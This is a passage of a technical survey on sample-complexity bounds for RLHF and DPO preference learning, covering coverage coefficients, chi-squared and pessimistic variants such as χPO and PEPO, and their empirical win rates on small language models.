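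Choosing which pairs people compare can improve coverage, but it cannot beat the n^(−1/2) rate. In the two-response problem, for example, every comparison is already between the two responses that matter, so there is no better pair to choose. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) proves a lower bound of e^(−5) · d/(4√n) when the learner chooses the pairs, and the paper's own method matches it up to constants and logarithms. This bound grows with d instead of √d because it covers a different class of problems.

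### A lower bound on the distance to a target policy

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues proved a different kind of lower bound for any learner whose compared responses all come from a fixed reference policy. It measures how far the learned policy is from a target policy, the best policy under the regularised criterion, rather than how much reward is lost.

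The construction has one prompt and d + 1 responses. The reference policy gives one common response with probability 1 − ε and splits the remaining ε evenly among d rare ones. The target policy is close to uniform. With d = 100 and ε = 1%, each rare response has a probability of 0.01% under the reference policy but about 1% under the target. About 98% of the sampled pairs contain the common response twice, so comparing them provides no information.

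The proof then has four steps.

1. Make a list of candidate targets. Each raises the log-weight of half the rare responses by a small amount τ and lowers the other half by τ. One can choose exponentially many such patterns, with log M proportional to d, so that any two differ on at least a fixed fraction of the responses.
2. Bound the information. The average divergence between two candidates is at most ετ² per comparison, because so few comparisons involve a rare response.
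3. Apply Fano's inequality. If nετ² is below a small multiple of d, the learner picks the wrong pattern at least half the time. The largest τ that allows this has τ² of order d/(nε).
4. Convert mistakes into distance. A wrong pattern is off by about τ on a fixed fraction of the rare responses. The sum of the errors in θ is then of order dτ, and the KL divergence from the target is of order τ².

Kim and colleagues write C for the largest coverage coefficient that any reference policy within a given distance of the target can have. Here that is d/ε, up to a constant. The two bounds become

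error in θ ≥ c · d · √(C/n) and KL(π* ‖ π̂) ≥ c · C/n.

The KL bound depends on d through C, which contains a factor of d. The reference policy used in the construction has a coverage coefficient of only about 1/ε, which is 100 in the example, while d/ε is 10,000. In terms of that coefficient, the KL bound is of order d · (1/ε)/n. The proof also requires τ ≤ 1/d, so the KL bound never exceeds the order of 1/d². The form C/n therefore applies only once n is above about Cd², which is 100 million in the example, ignoring constants.

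Kim and colleagues describe the proof as an application of the 1999 Yang-Barron method, which combines Fano's inequality with a general bound on the information I. If every distribution in the class has a divergence of at most κ² per sample from one of N representative distributions, then n samples carry at most log N + nκ² of information about which member of the class produced them. A minimax rate then follows from how many members are far apart and how many representatives it takes to approximate them all. In this construction, the candidates are so similar that the average divergence between pairs is enough to bound I.

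They measure distance to the target because a policy with a high expected reward can still show what they call model collapse. In the example, a policy that always gives the same rare response has a performance gap of at most 2τ, which is no more than 0.02. Its KL divergence from the target is infinite because it never gives the other responses. The policy is therefore a complete failure by the theorem's measure but nearly perfect by the performance gap, which the √(d/n) bounds use.

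The rate of C/n is also less of an improvement over √(C/n) than it looks, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. If a policy's KL divergence from the target is K, its expected reward differs from the target's by at most √(K/2) times the reward range. A divergence of order C/n therefore allows a reward difference of up to order √(C/n). Lower bounds for the regularised gap need a separate argument.

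For an upper bound, Kim and colleagues cite *Beyond RLHF* (2025), which proves that maximum likelihood achieves a KL divergence of order C · log|Π|/n. Here Π is a finite policy class that includes the target, and C is a coverage coefficient for that class. For d parameters, log|Π| is roughly d, and Kim and colleagues say this factor can be removed when the target is nearly uniform. However, the bound omits constants that depend on the size of the rewards and can be very large.

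### The missing factor

The same issue affects the linear case. The lower bound of Zhu and colleagues has nothing to match the exponential factor 1/γ in their upper bound. In terms of the reward range R, that factor is

1/γ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R).

The lemma as printed has the cap on a single reward in place of R, but the proof uses twice that cap, because one reward can be at the top of its range and another at the bottom. Raising R from 0 to 5 multiplies the data needed by about 1,400, because the data needed grows with the square of 1/γ. If each reward is capped at 5, two rewards can differ by up to 10, and the multiplier is about 30 million. According to *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025), nearly all existing bounds for RLHF, offline and online, contain a factor exponential in the size of the rewards.

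The lower bound lacks the factor because its construction uses rewards that are all close together. Every comparison is then almost a coin flip, and labels from such comparisons carry the most information about small differences in reward. The upper and lower bounds therefore match only if we treat R as fixed.

The theorem of Shah and colleagues has the same weakness. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their upper bound on squared error grows like e^(2R), while their lower bound shrinks like e^(−R). They also show that without a limit on the rewards, the worst-case error is infinite, because with probability at least 2^(−n) the better item wins every comparison, and multiplying all the scores by a million then fits the data equally well. But this result is about estimating scores, and a learner that only has to pick the better of two items would pick correctly from such data.

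### Why near-certain labels carry little information

Suppose two good responses, A and B, have rewards 5.5 and 5 higher than that of a poor response. In 1,000 comparisons with the poor response, A loses about 4.1 times and B about 6.7 times. If B's reward is known, A must be compared with the poor response about 3,900 times before its advantage over B reaches two standard errors. If people compare A with B directly, A wins 62% of the time, and about 67 comparisons are enough.

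*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) describes an extreme case with three outcomes, where the better of any two always wins the comparison. The labels then show the order of the outcomes but not how much better one is than another. If one action leads to the middle outcome and another leads to either the best or the worst at random, no number of comparisons can show which action is better.

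A large reward range does not increase the worst-case gap when people compare the top candidates with each other. In the two-response problem, this gap is 0.34/√n however large the rewards can be. A large range becomes a problem when the data relate good responses to each other only through comparisons with a bad one.

### Is the exponential factor necessary offline?

The lower bound of Zhu and colleagues does not settle this, but the two-response argument partly does. Suppose responses A and B both have rewards about R higher than that of a poor response. Half of the comparisons pair A with the poor response, and the other half pair B with it. The learner is told B's exact reward, which can only help, and A's reward is either Δ higher or Δ lower than B's.

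For small Δ, each comparison of A with the poor response has a divergence of about 2γΔ², because γ is the slope of the logistic function at R. There are n/2 such comparisons, so the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality gives a gap of at least about (Δ/4) · exp(−nγΔ²). With the best choice of Δ, this is

0.11/√(γn) ≈ 0.11 · e^(R/2)/√n for large R.

The approximation holds once n is well above e^R. At n = 10,000, the bound is 0.002 for R = 0 and 0.013 for R = 5. Poor coverage can't explain the difference, because A and B each appear in half of the comparisons and Λ is only √2.

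In the worst case, the amount of data any offline learner needs therefore grows at least like e^R, where R is the reward range. The upper bound of Zhu and colleagues grows like e^(2R). The table gives the data needed relative to R = 0.

| Reward range R | Chance that the better response wins | Multiplier required by the lower bound | Multiplier in the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
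| 3 | 95% | 5.5 | 31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 38 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5,500 | 30 million |

The remaining difference seems to come from the proof of the upper bound rather than from the method. The proof combines the lowest possible curvature of the fitting loss with the highest possible label noise, but these don't occur together. When one response almost always wins, the curvature is low and the labels also vary very little. The asymptotic analysis in the same paper accounts for both, and it implies that for very large n, the error of maximum likelihood grows with 1/√γ instead of 1/γ, which matches the lower bound.

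*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) gives an upper bound of this milder kind for a learner that chooses its own comparisons. The bound is proportional to √(κ/n), apart from logarithms and factors for the dimension and the size of θ. Here κ measures how flat the logistic function can get, and it may be exponential in the size of θ. The paper conjectures that √κ is unavoidable when the gap is measured in rewards. Related work on bandits with yes-or-no feedback removed κ from the main term, but it measures the gap in probabilities, which can be small even when two responses have very different rewards, because both may win almost every time.

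How much the factor matters for a real dataset depends on how the pairs were sampled. Suppose that A and B each make up 1% of a reference policy's responses, and the other 98% are a common response whose reward is lower by R. A million random pairs would include about 200 comparisons of A with B and 19,600 of each with the common response. The standard error of the estimated difference between A and B is then about 0.02 for R = 0, 0.09 for R = 5 and 0.14 for R = 10. It hardly grows for larger R, because almost all the information comes from the 200 direct comparisons. Without those comparisons, the standard error at R = 10 would be about 1.5.

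When both responses in a pair come from the same reference policy, the data requirement grows exponentially at first but eventually levels off at a multiple of C², because only about one pair in C² compares two good responses.

The same reasoning shows that the lower bound of Kim and colleagues is too low for their own construction. In that construction, the common response has a reward about 9 lower than the rare ones when d = 100 and ε = 1%, so a rare response almost always wins against the common one. The proof treats these comparisons as if either response were about equally likely to win. Nearly all the information comes from comparisons between two rare responses, which make up a share ε² of the data. A more careful count would raise the KL bound by a factor of order 1/ε. This doesn't contradict the upper bound in *Beyond RLHF*, because the constants omitted from that bound depend on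 the reward range.

### Removing the factor with new comparisons

If the problem is a lack of comparisons between good responses, a learner that can request new comparisons can avoid it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) based an algorithm called SE-POPO on this idea in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. Earlier researchers had conjectured that the exponential factor might be unavoidable even with online data.

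Each comparison is between a response from the policy in training and one from an opponent policy, which is initially the reference policy. The algorithm trains a policy to beat the opponent as often as possible, makes that policy the new opponent, and repeats this about R times. If the opponent is far below the best policy, the best policy would beat it almost every time. A trained policy with nearly the same win rate must then exceed the opponent's reward by at least a constant. After about R rounds, the opponent is good enough for comparisons with it to be informative.

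The proof relies on a lemma that converts win rates into rewards. Let y* be the best response, y the learner's and y′ the opponent's. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20R · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

The conversion introduces a factor of 20R instead of one that is exponential in R. If y is much worse than y*, it also has a clearly lower win rate against y′ than y* does, because y beats y′ at most about 73% of the time.

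SE-POPO needs on the order of dR⁷/ε² comparisons to reach a gap of ε, up to logarithmic factors and the log of the number of candidate reward functions. The main theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, whereas Zhu and colleagues assume linear rewards. An appendix extends the theorem to more general classes. The power of 7 is high enough that, ignoring constants, R⁷ is smaller than e^(2R) only when R is above about 6.6, and smaller than e^R only when R is above about 21. The theorem proves that online learning can avoid exponential growth in R, but it doesn't guarantee fewer comparisons at moderate reward ranges.

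Chen and colleagues note that the algorithm would still need exponentially many rounds if the opponent remained the reference policy. They tested the choice of opponent by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with repeated rounds of DPO, using a reward model to label the pairs. In one version, both responses came from the latest policy, while in the other, one came from the initial model. After the second round, both versions beat the initial model about 87% of the time. After the third, the rates were 91% with two current responses and 89% with one. The win rates differed little, but the distribution of rewards kept shifting when both responses were current and hardly changed when one came from the initial model.

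## How much does missing data cost, and does pessimism pay for it?

The cost of missing data depends on whether a method needs the data to cover one good policy or every policy it might output.

### One good policy or every policy

When both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy, the usual coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C^π = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], where π generates the response y.

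The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy and grows as π puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Single-policy coverage is the value of C^π for the best policy π*, or for another policy that the learner is compared with. All-policy coverage is the largest C^π over the set Π of policies that the learner might output. Some papers define the coefficient by the largest ratio instead of the average.

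Suppose the reference policy gives the best response to a single prompt with probability 0.1 and a bad response with probability 0.0001. A policy that always gives response y has C^π = 1/π_ref(y).

| | Best response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference policy | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Expected appearances among 10,000 sampled responses | 1,000 | 1 |
| C^π of the policy that always gives it | 10 | 10,000 |
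| KL divergence of that policy from the reference policy | 2.3 | 9.2 |

If no response is rarer than the bad one, single-policy coverage is 10 and all-policy coverage is 10,000. When the gap is of order √(C/n), a guarantee based on all-policy coverage requires 1,000 times as much data as one based on single-policy coverage to reach the same gap. But a policy's coefficient only gets near 10,000 if it gives the bad response very often. Giving it 1% of the time adds only 0.01²/0.0001 = 1.

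The guarantee for plain DPO depends on all-policy coverage. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, state it as a regularised gap of order

√(C_max · R² e^(4R) · log(|Π|/δ) / n),

where C_max is the all-policy coefficient and R caps the rewards. The maximum appears because, without pessimism, the learner may overrate the policy it chooses, which could be any policy in Π.

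In a language model, y is a whole response. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (word pieces), there are about 10^249 possible summaries of 53 tokens, so the reference policy must give at least one of them a probability of 10^(−249) or less. If Π contains every policy, the all-policy coefficient is therefore at least 10^249, and a guarantee that depends on it is too loose to be useful.

Single-policy coverage can be just as bad if the target policy always gives one particular long response. If the target instead samples only from the best 10% of the reference policy's responses, in the same proportions, the ratio is 10 for every response it gives, so C^π is 10 regardless of response length. For language models, a single-policy guarantee is therefore most useful for targets that improve moderately on the reference policy.

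### How DPO can fail

DPO chooses the policy that maximises

Σ log σ( (1/η) · [log(π(y₊ | x)/π_ref(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x)/π_ref(y₋ | x))] ),

where the sum runs over the comparisons, y₊ is the winner and y₋ is the loser. The quantity (1/η) · log(π/π_ref) plays the part of the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, and is known as the implicit reward.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, construct a problem with three responses in which the reference policy never gives the third. They assume that the implicit reward is nearly correct, on average, for responses from the reference policy. Suppose η = 10 and the implicit rewards of the first two responses are each too low by 0.01. Each of these responses then has e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its optimal probability, and the remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to the third response. The KL divergence from the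 reference policy is then infinite, and the regularised value is minus infinity.

The infinity comes from the KL term. In ordinary reward, this policy loses at most 9.5% of the reward range, and the loss shrinks as the implicit reward gets more accurate. But the assumption about accuracy also favors DPO, as Song and colleagues point out, because comparisons only determine reward differences. Lowering both implicit rewards by the same amount leaves the DPO objective unchanged. The data is therefore fit exactly as well as at the optimum by a policy that gives the third response 99% of the time and splits the rest between the first two in the right ratio.

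A language model gives every sequence some probability, so the divergence would be finite in practice. If the third response had a reference probability of 10^(−30), moving 9.5% of the probability to it would add about 6.3 to the KL divergence, which at η = 10 would lower the regularised value by about 0.63.

Song and colleagues also prove that all-policy coverage is enough for DPO. If π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) is at most C_all for every policy and response, DPO's regularised gap is of order C_all · √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on responses from the reference policy. The proof bounds the gap by the error on pairs of responses, one from the best policy and one from the learned policy. Such a pair is at most C_all² times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the mean squared error is at most C_all² times as large, and taking the square root gives the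 factor C_all.

With C_all = 10,000, as in the table, the root-mean-square error must be below 0.0001 for the bound to fall below 1, ignoring constants. The two results match only on whether coverage has to exist, since the construction doesn't show that the gap must grow in proportion to C_all.

### Why the KL penalty doesn't fix this

DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but its loss doesn't penalize the policy for moving probability to responses the dataset doesn't cover. Computing the KL penalty requires responses sampled from the learned policy, and DPO never samples any. It compares π with π_ref only on responses in the dataset.

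RLHF with a separate reward model samples from the learned policy but needs no new human labels. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's outputs stay between −R′ and R′, the learned policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2ηR′. The data then only have to cover policies within that bound.

That condition can still be hard to meet, because a policy with a modest KL divergence can have a very large probability ratio. With a KL limit of 5, for example, a policy can give a response half the time even if its reference probability is only about 0.00002, a ratio of 22,000. In the table, the bad response has only four times the KL divergence of the best one but 1,000 times the coverage coefficient. Song and colleagues conjecture that KL-regularised RLHF can't achieve a meaningful guarantee from single-policy coverage alone.

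### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace the penalty with one that grows as fast as the coverage coefficient. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · E[(π/π_ref − 1)²], where π_ref generates the response.

The χ²-divergence of π from π_ref equals (C^π − 1)/2, so penalising it penalises poor coverage. The resulting algorithm, χPO, differs from DPO by one line. It replaces log z with z + log z for both the winning and losing responses, where z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). It also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to the range [−2R, 2R].

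The new function follows from the penalty. If the penalty is the average of f(z) under the reference policy, the best policy satisfies r = (1/η) · f′(z) + constant, under a technical condition. For KL, f(z) = z log z, which gives the log z in DPO. Adding ½(z − 1)² to f adds z to the derivative. The chi-squared penalty can't be used alone because its best policy may set some probabilities to zero, where the formula for r fails. The KL term keeps every probability positive, and any positive weight on it up to 1 gives the same guarantee.

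The penalty also changes how far the best policy can move. The ratio z can reach about e^(ηR) under KL regularisation, but is at most of order 1 + ηR with the chi-squared term. For η = 20 and R = 1, these expressions equal about 485 million and 21.

To see why this is a form of pessimism, let ε now be the root-mean-square error in the estimated reward difference between two responses from the reference policy. If one of the two responses comes from π instead, the average error is at most about √(C^π) · ε. The chi-squared penalty subtracts about C^π/(2η), so the learner can overrate its own policy by at most

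√(C^π) · ε − C^π/(2η) ≤ ηε²/2.

The right-hand side doesn't contain C^π, so it holds however badly the data cover the chosen policy. For the best policy, the error and the penalty both count against it. Adding everything up, and ignoring constants,

Gap ≤ √C* · ε + C*/η + ηε²,

where C* is the coverage coefficient of the best policy. Setting η = √C*/ε makes all three terms equal. Since ε is of order R e^(2R) · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n), the gap is of order

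R e^(2R) · √(C* · log(|Π|/δ) / n).

Pessimistic maximum likelihood has the same kind of guarantee, but χPO needs no confidence set and works with general policy classes.

The bound assumes that the policy class contains the best policy under the mixed penalty. It also assumes the best η, which depends on C*. The learner doesn't know C*, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose η from data. Choosing η without C* gives a bound with C* in place of √C*.

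Another assumption is that implicit reward differences are capped for all pairs of responses, including pairs that nobody compared. The cap prevents the failure in the three-response problem because it limits a rare response's probability to a small multiple of its reference probability. Huang and colleagues suggest enforcing the cap by clipping, but the clip in the training objective acts only on compared pairs.

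Single-policy coverage is also not enough without the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences can be circular, the usual goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data cover such a policy with a coefficient of at most 2, but every algorithm has an error of at least 1/8 on one of them for every n. To know that no other policy beats this one, the learner also needs data on the alternatives.

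### The two penalties on one problem

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that has one prompt and four responses. In the table, n = 10,000, and the learner knows that the true reward function is one of two candidates.

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Reward under the other candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y₂ | 0.005% | 1 | 0 |
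| y₃ | 0.005% | 0 | 1 |
| y₄ | 49.99% | 0 | 0 |

There is about a 13.5% chance that neither y₂ nor y₃ appears in any of the 10,000 comparisons. The candidates then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. We can't expect the learner to find y₂, but it could still give y₁, which the data cover well. The next table shows what happens if it picks the wrong candidate and then computes the best policy under each penalty. The gap is relative to always giving y₁.

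| η | KL: probability of y₃ | KL: gap | Chi-squared plus KL: probability of y₃ | Chi-squared plus KL: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.01 | 0.03% | 0.02 |
| 18.4 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.05% | 0.0006 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.5 | 0.24% | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.01 |

The KL policy does reasonably well near η = log n, which is 9.2 here, but doubling η from there makes it perform very badly. The chi-squared policy stays within about 0.02 of y₁ over a hundredfold range of η. Careful tuning of η would therefore make DPO work in this problem, but Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which no value of η works.

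When the KL policy overoptimises in this example, it lowers the probability of both y₁ and y₄, the only responses in the data. In practice, researchers have also seen DPO lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses during training.

This isn't always a bad sign. Song and colleagues give an example with three initially equally likely responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the data contain comparisons of only the first two, whose rewards are 0 and 1. If the reward is linear in the features, the third response must have a reward of 2. At η = 1, the best regularised policy gives the three responses probabilities of about 9%, 24% and 67%. Both compared responses have become less likely, and the policy correctly favours the third, which is not in the data. This is possible because the responses share features, which the coverage coefficient C^π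 does not take into account.

### Data from other models

χPO assumes that the compared responses came from the reference policy. Often they didn't. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains responses from a pool of language models that includes GPT-4, and developers training a smaller model can't look up the probabilities that GPT-4 gave its responses.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) handles this case with PEPO, a three-step algorithm.

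1. Split the comparisons into L separate subsets.
2. Train one policy on each subset with a version of DPO that slightly shrinks the estimated reward differences. Each policy is a small add-on to the same base model.
3. Give each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the L policies gives it, after a correction that puts their implicit rewards on a common scale.

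Taking the minimum probability across policies marks down responses that the data barely cover, because policies trained on different data tend to disagree about them. For example, if three policies give one response probabilities of 30%, 28% and 1%, and give another 20%, 22% and 19%, the minimums are 1% and 19%. The second response therefore ends up 19 times as likely as the first (leaving out the correction).

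Summing these minimums over all possible responses is infeasible, so PEPO draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability that depends on the minimum. Sampling takes longer when the policies differ. In their large experiments, Barla and colleagues instead approximated this by applying the minimum token by token.

They prove a bound on the regularised gap for problems with finite numbers of prompts and responses, X and A:

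√(C* · e^R · X · A² · log(1/δ) / n), up to logarithms and powers of R.

Here C* measures how well the actual data distribution covers the best policy, and the learner needs to know neither. The amount of data grows like e^R, apart from those powers. That is the exponential growth that the two-response argument showed to be unavoidable offline, whereas the χPO bound implies growth like e^(4R). (There is also a version that falls as 1/n under strong regularisation.)

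The bound's factor of A², where A is the number of possible responses, makes it useless for language models. The theory also calls for more policies than the experiments used. With 100 prompts, 10 responses each and a 5% failure probability, it sets the number of policies, L, to 43, while the experiments worked best with two or three. Barla and colleagues leave open whether a DPO-like method can have a single-policy guarantee for general policy classes when the data distribution is unknown.

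Chi and colleagues describe value-incentivised preference optimisation, which applies pessimism when fitting the reward function. Among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, it favours those under which even the best policy would have a low value. Comparisons determine rewards only up to an additive constant, so the method sets the average reward under a chosen calibration policy to zero.

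Substituting DPO's formula for the reward then turns the method into the DPO objective plus an imitation term, which raises the probability of responses from the calibration policy. With linear rewards and sufficient coverage, the method's gap shrinks as 1/√n up to logarithmic factors, but Barla and colleagues note that the analysis still contains an all-policy coverage term. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with an imitation term has no single-policy guarantee in general unless the policy class is convex, and the policies a neural network can represent do not form a convex class.

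### Tests on language models

In common training pipelines, developers rely on the KL penalty or stop DPO after a few passes over the data, rather than building confidence sets. Researchers have compared several pessimistic alternatives with these methods, mostly on small models.

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the data.

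| η | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 20 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 20 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 200 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 200 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is a standard setting for DPO, and the difference there is well within the noise. χPO does better than DPO when training is longer or the regularisation is weaker. This agrees with the four-response example, where the chi-squared penalty mainly widened the range of safe settings. But χPO still lost about eight points between the second and fourth epochs at η = 20.

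Song and colleagues tested their explanation of DPO's weakness with HyPO, a method that adds a KL penalty computed on unlabelled responses sampled from the policy during training. On TL;DR, with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 44.4% to 50.5% for one with 2.8 billion. The KL divergence from the reference policy fell from 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger one.

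They also trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of instruction-following, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the score was 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO. HyPO's advantage over DPO supports the diagnosis that DPO's penalty misses uncovered responses, but it isn't evidence for pessimism as such, because HyPO has no explicit measure of uncertainty.

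Barla and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose over the first few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 at each method's best epoch:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
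| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO combines several trained policies, which can improve results for reasons unrelated to pessimism. It also generates responses more slowly than DPO, and it produces a sampling procedure rather than a single model that developers could train further. Using too many policies reduced performance on two of the models, since each policy then learned from less data.

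*Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports the test closest to the original theory. Its method computes an uncertainty for each response from the graph of comparisons and subtracts it from the estimated reward. In a simulated grid world with uneven data, the method had a 6.9% higher return than DPO and 73% fewer constraint violations.

The language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B and a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. It replaced the graph calculation with a score for how ambiguous each comparison was under the trained model. The share of comparisons that the model ranked correctly stayed at 58%. The average difference in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses rose from 22.0 to 23.1, but this is only weak evidence of whether the model's own responses got better.

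Çağatan and Akgün (*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, 2025) report that they could not reproduce the χPO results. They also argue that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent offline overoptimisation, in which further training on an estimated reward lowers the true reward. Their main example is SimPO, a method like DPO but without a reference model. Its implicit reward is the average log-probability per token, and the winner's reward must exceed the loser's by a fixed margin. SimPO has performed well on standard benchmarks without explicit pessimism.

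Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia-1B on TL;DR with SimPO. At a learning rate of 10^(−6), which suits DPO, the model overoptimised at every margin they tried, and larger margins made the overoptimisation worse. At one fifth of that rate, SimPO worked well. In a DPO run, they found that the reference model's contribution to the reward difference stayed within a narrow range, much like SimPO's fixed margin. They conclude that stability depends on the combination of learning rate, margin and model capacity. Their evidence comes from one small model on one task, with a single run per setting. There is wider support for the claim that a reference model isn't enough to prevent overoptimisation, since DPO has one and still got worse with more training in both Huang's and Barla's experiments.

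### Pessimism in disguise, or more caution than necessary?

Ordinary training may already be pessimistic, which would reconcile the theory with practice. A KL penalty, a low learning rate and a single epoch all keep the policy close to the reference policy, where the reward estimates are most reliable. If these measures keep C^π below some limit for every policy that training can reach, all-policy coverage holds with that limit, and greedy methods have a guarantee too. This fits the finding that DPO ties with χPO at the standard setting but collapses at η = 200.

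The measured distances are hard to reconcile with this explanation, at least if coverage means C^π. The average of a ratio is never below the exponential of its average logarithm, so C^π is at least e^KL. The smaller DPO model that Song and colleagues trained has a KL divergence of 45, so its C^π is at least 3 × 10^19. HyPO's KL divergence of 27 implies a C^π of more than 10^11. At these values, a bound of order √(C/n) is vacuous for any dataset that people could collect, yet the summaries these policies wrote often won.

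The other explanation is that the theorems require more coverage than language models need. C^π treats each response as unrelated to every other, while a network can apply what it learns from one summary to many similar ones. In the linear case, the coverage factor of Zhu and colleagues accounts for this, so a response can be well covered without appearing in any comparison. Nobody has an equally usable measure for neural networks. SimPO's results also suggest that explicit pessimism is unnecessary in some settings. But a win rate that falls from 55.8% to 38.0% over four epochs shows that the danger is real for language models, even if C^π greatly exaggerates it.

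The experiments support limiting how far a policy moves more clearly than they support estimating uncertainty for each response. They also show that ordinary safeguards have a practical drawback, since someone has to choose η and decide when to stop. Barla and colleagues found that stopping DPO at the lowest validation loss selected a worse model than the best one available. Choosing by response quality works better, but it requires a person or another model to judge new responses, and an offline learner by definition has no such judgements. A method that works over a wide range of settings needs fewer of these judgements.

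## Does measuring against a regularised target give a faster rate?

Almost every bound so far shrinks like n^(−1/2). The regularised gap, which counts the KL penalty as part of each policy's value, can shrink like 1/n. But the policy's answers may not improve that fast, because the regularised optimum may earn less reward than the best policy.

### Why small errors cost so little

Recall that the best regularised policy for a single prompt is

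π_η(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(η r(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward, as DPO does, gives r(y) = (1/η) · [log(π_η(y)/π_ref(y)) + log Z]. Substituting this into the regularised value of any policy π cancels the reference policy and leaves

V_η(π) = (1/η) · log Z − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_η).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only for π_η. Therefore

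Regularised gap(π) = (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_η).

Now suppose the learner's estimated reward is r̂ = r + h, where h(y) is the error on response y, and the learner puts r̂ into the formula for the best policy. Its policy is then proportional to π_η(y) · exp(η h(y)). For small errors, expanding the KL divergence gives

Regularised gap ≈ (η/2) · Var(h),

where the variance is over responses from π_η. There is no term proportional to h itself, because V_η is flat at its maximum. The squared error of a fitted linear reward is of order d/n on well-covered responses, so the regularised gap is of order ηd/n. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt has no variance and costs nothing, so it doesn't matter that comparisons leave that constant undetermined.

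A greedy policy lacks this protection because a tiny error can flip its choice. The table shows one unlucky estimate for two responses, A and B, that the reference policy gives equally often. A is slightly better, but B looks better in the data. A's true advantage is smaller in the second column because the worst-case problem changes with n.

| | 100 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
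| Standard error of the estimated difference | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| True advantage of A | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Estimated advantage of A | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Performance gap of the greedy policy | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Regularised gap of the regularised policy at η = 10 | 0.046 | 0.0005 |

With 100 times as much data, the greedy policy's loss falls tenfold and the regularised gap falls about ninetyfold.

### From all-policy to single-policy coverage

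Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, explain why earlier analyses of the regularised gap gave only the slow rate. Those proofs split the gap into three parts, as Zhu and colleagues did, and discard the part that contains the KL terms. The remaining parts are proportional to the reward error, which is of order 1/√n.

Keeping the KL terms gives a bound of η · E[h²], but the average is over responses from some policy between π_η and the learned one. Nobody knows in advance which policy that is, so the proof needs all-policy coverage. The paper measures coverage by a coefficient D², the largest value of a ratio over all responses and all pairs of candidate reward functions. The ratio is the pair's squared difference on the response divided by their mean squared difference on the reference policy's responses. In the linear case, D²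 is at most the square of the coverage factor that Zhu and colleagues use.

For a learner with only reference-policy data, the argument gives a sample complexity of order

η · D² · log N / ε,

where N again measures the size of the reward class. The algorithm in the 2024 paper collects a second batch of labels on responses from a partly trained policy, so it isn't offline. Learning from comparisons instead of scores multiplies the bound by e^B, where B caps the reward.

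Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, removed the need for all-policy coverage by adding pessimism. Their method fits a reward function, subtracts a larger penalty from the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly, and puts these reduced rewards into the formula for π_η.

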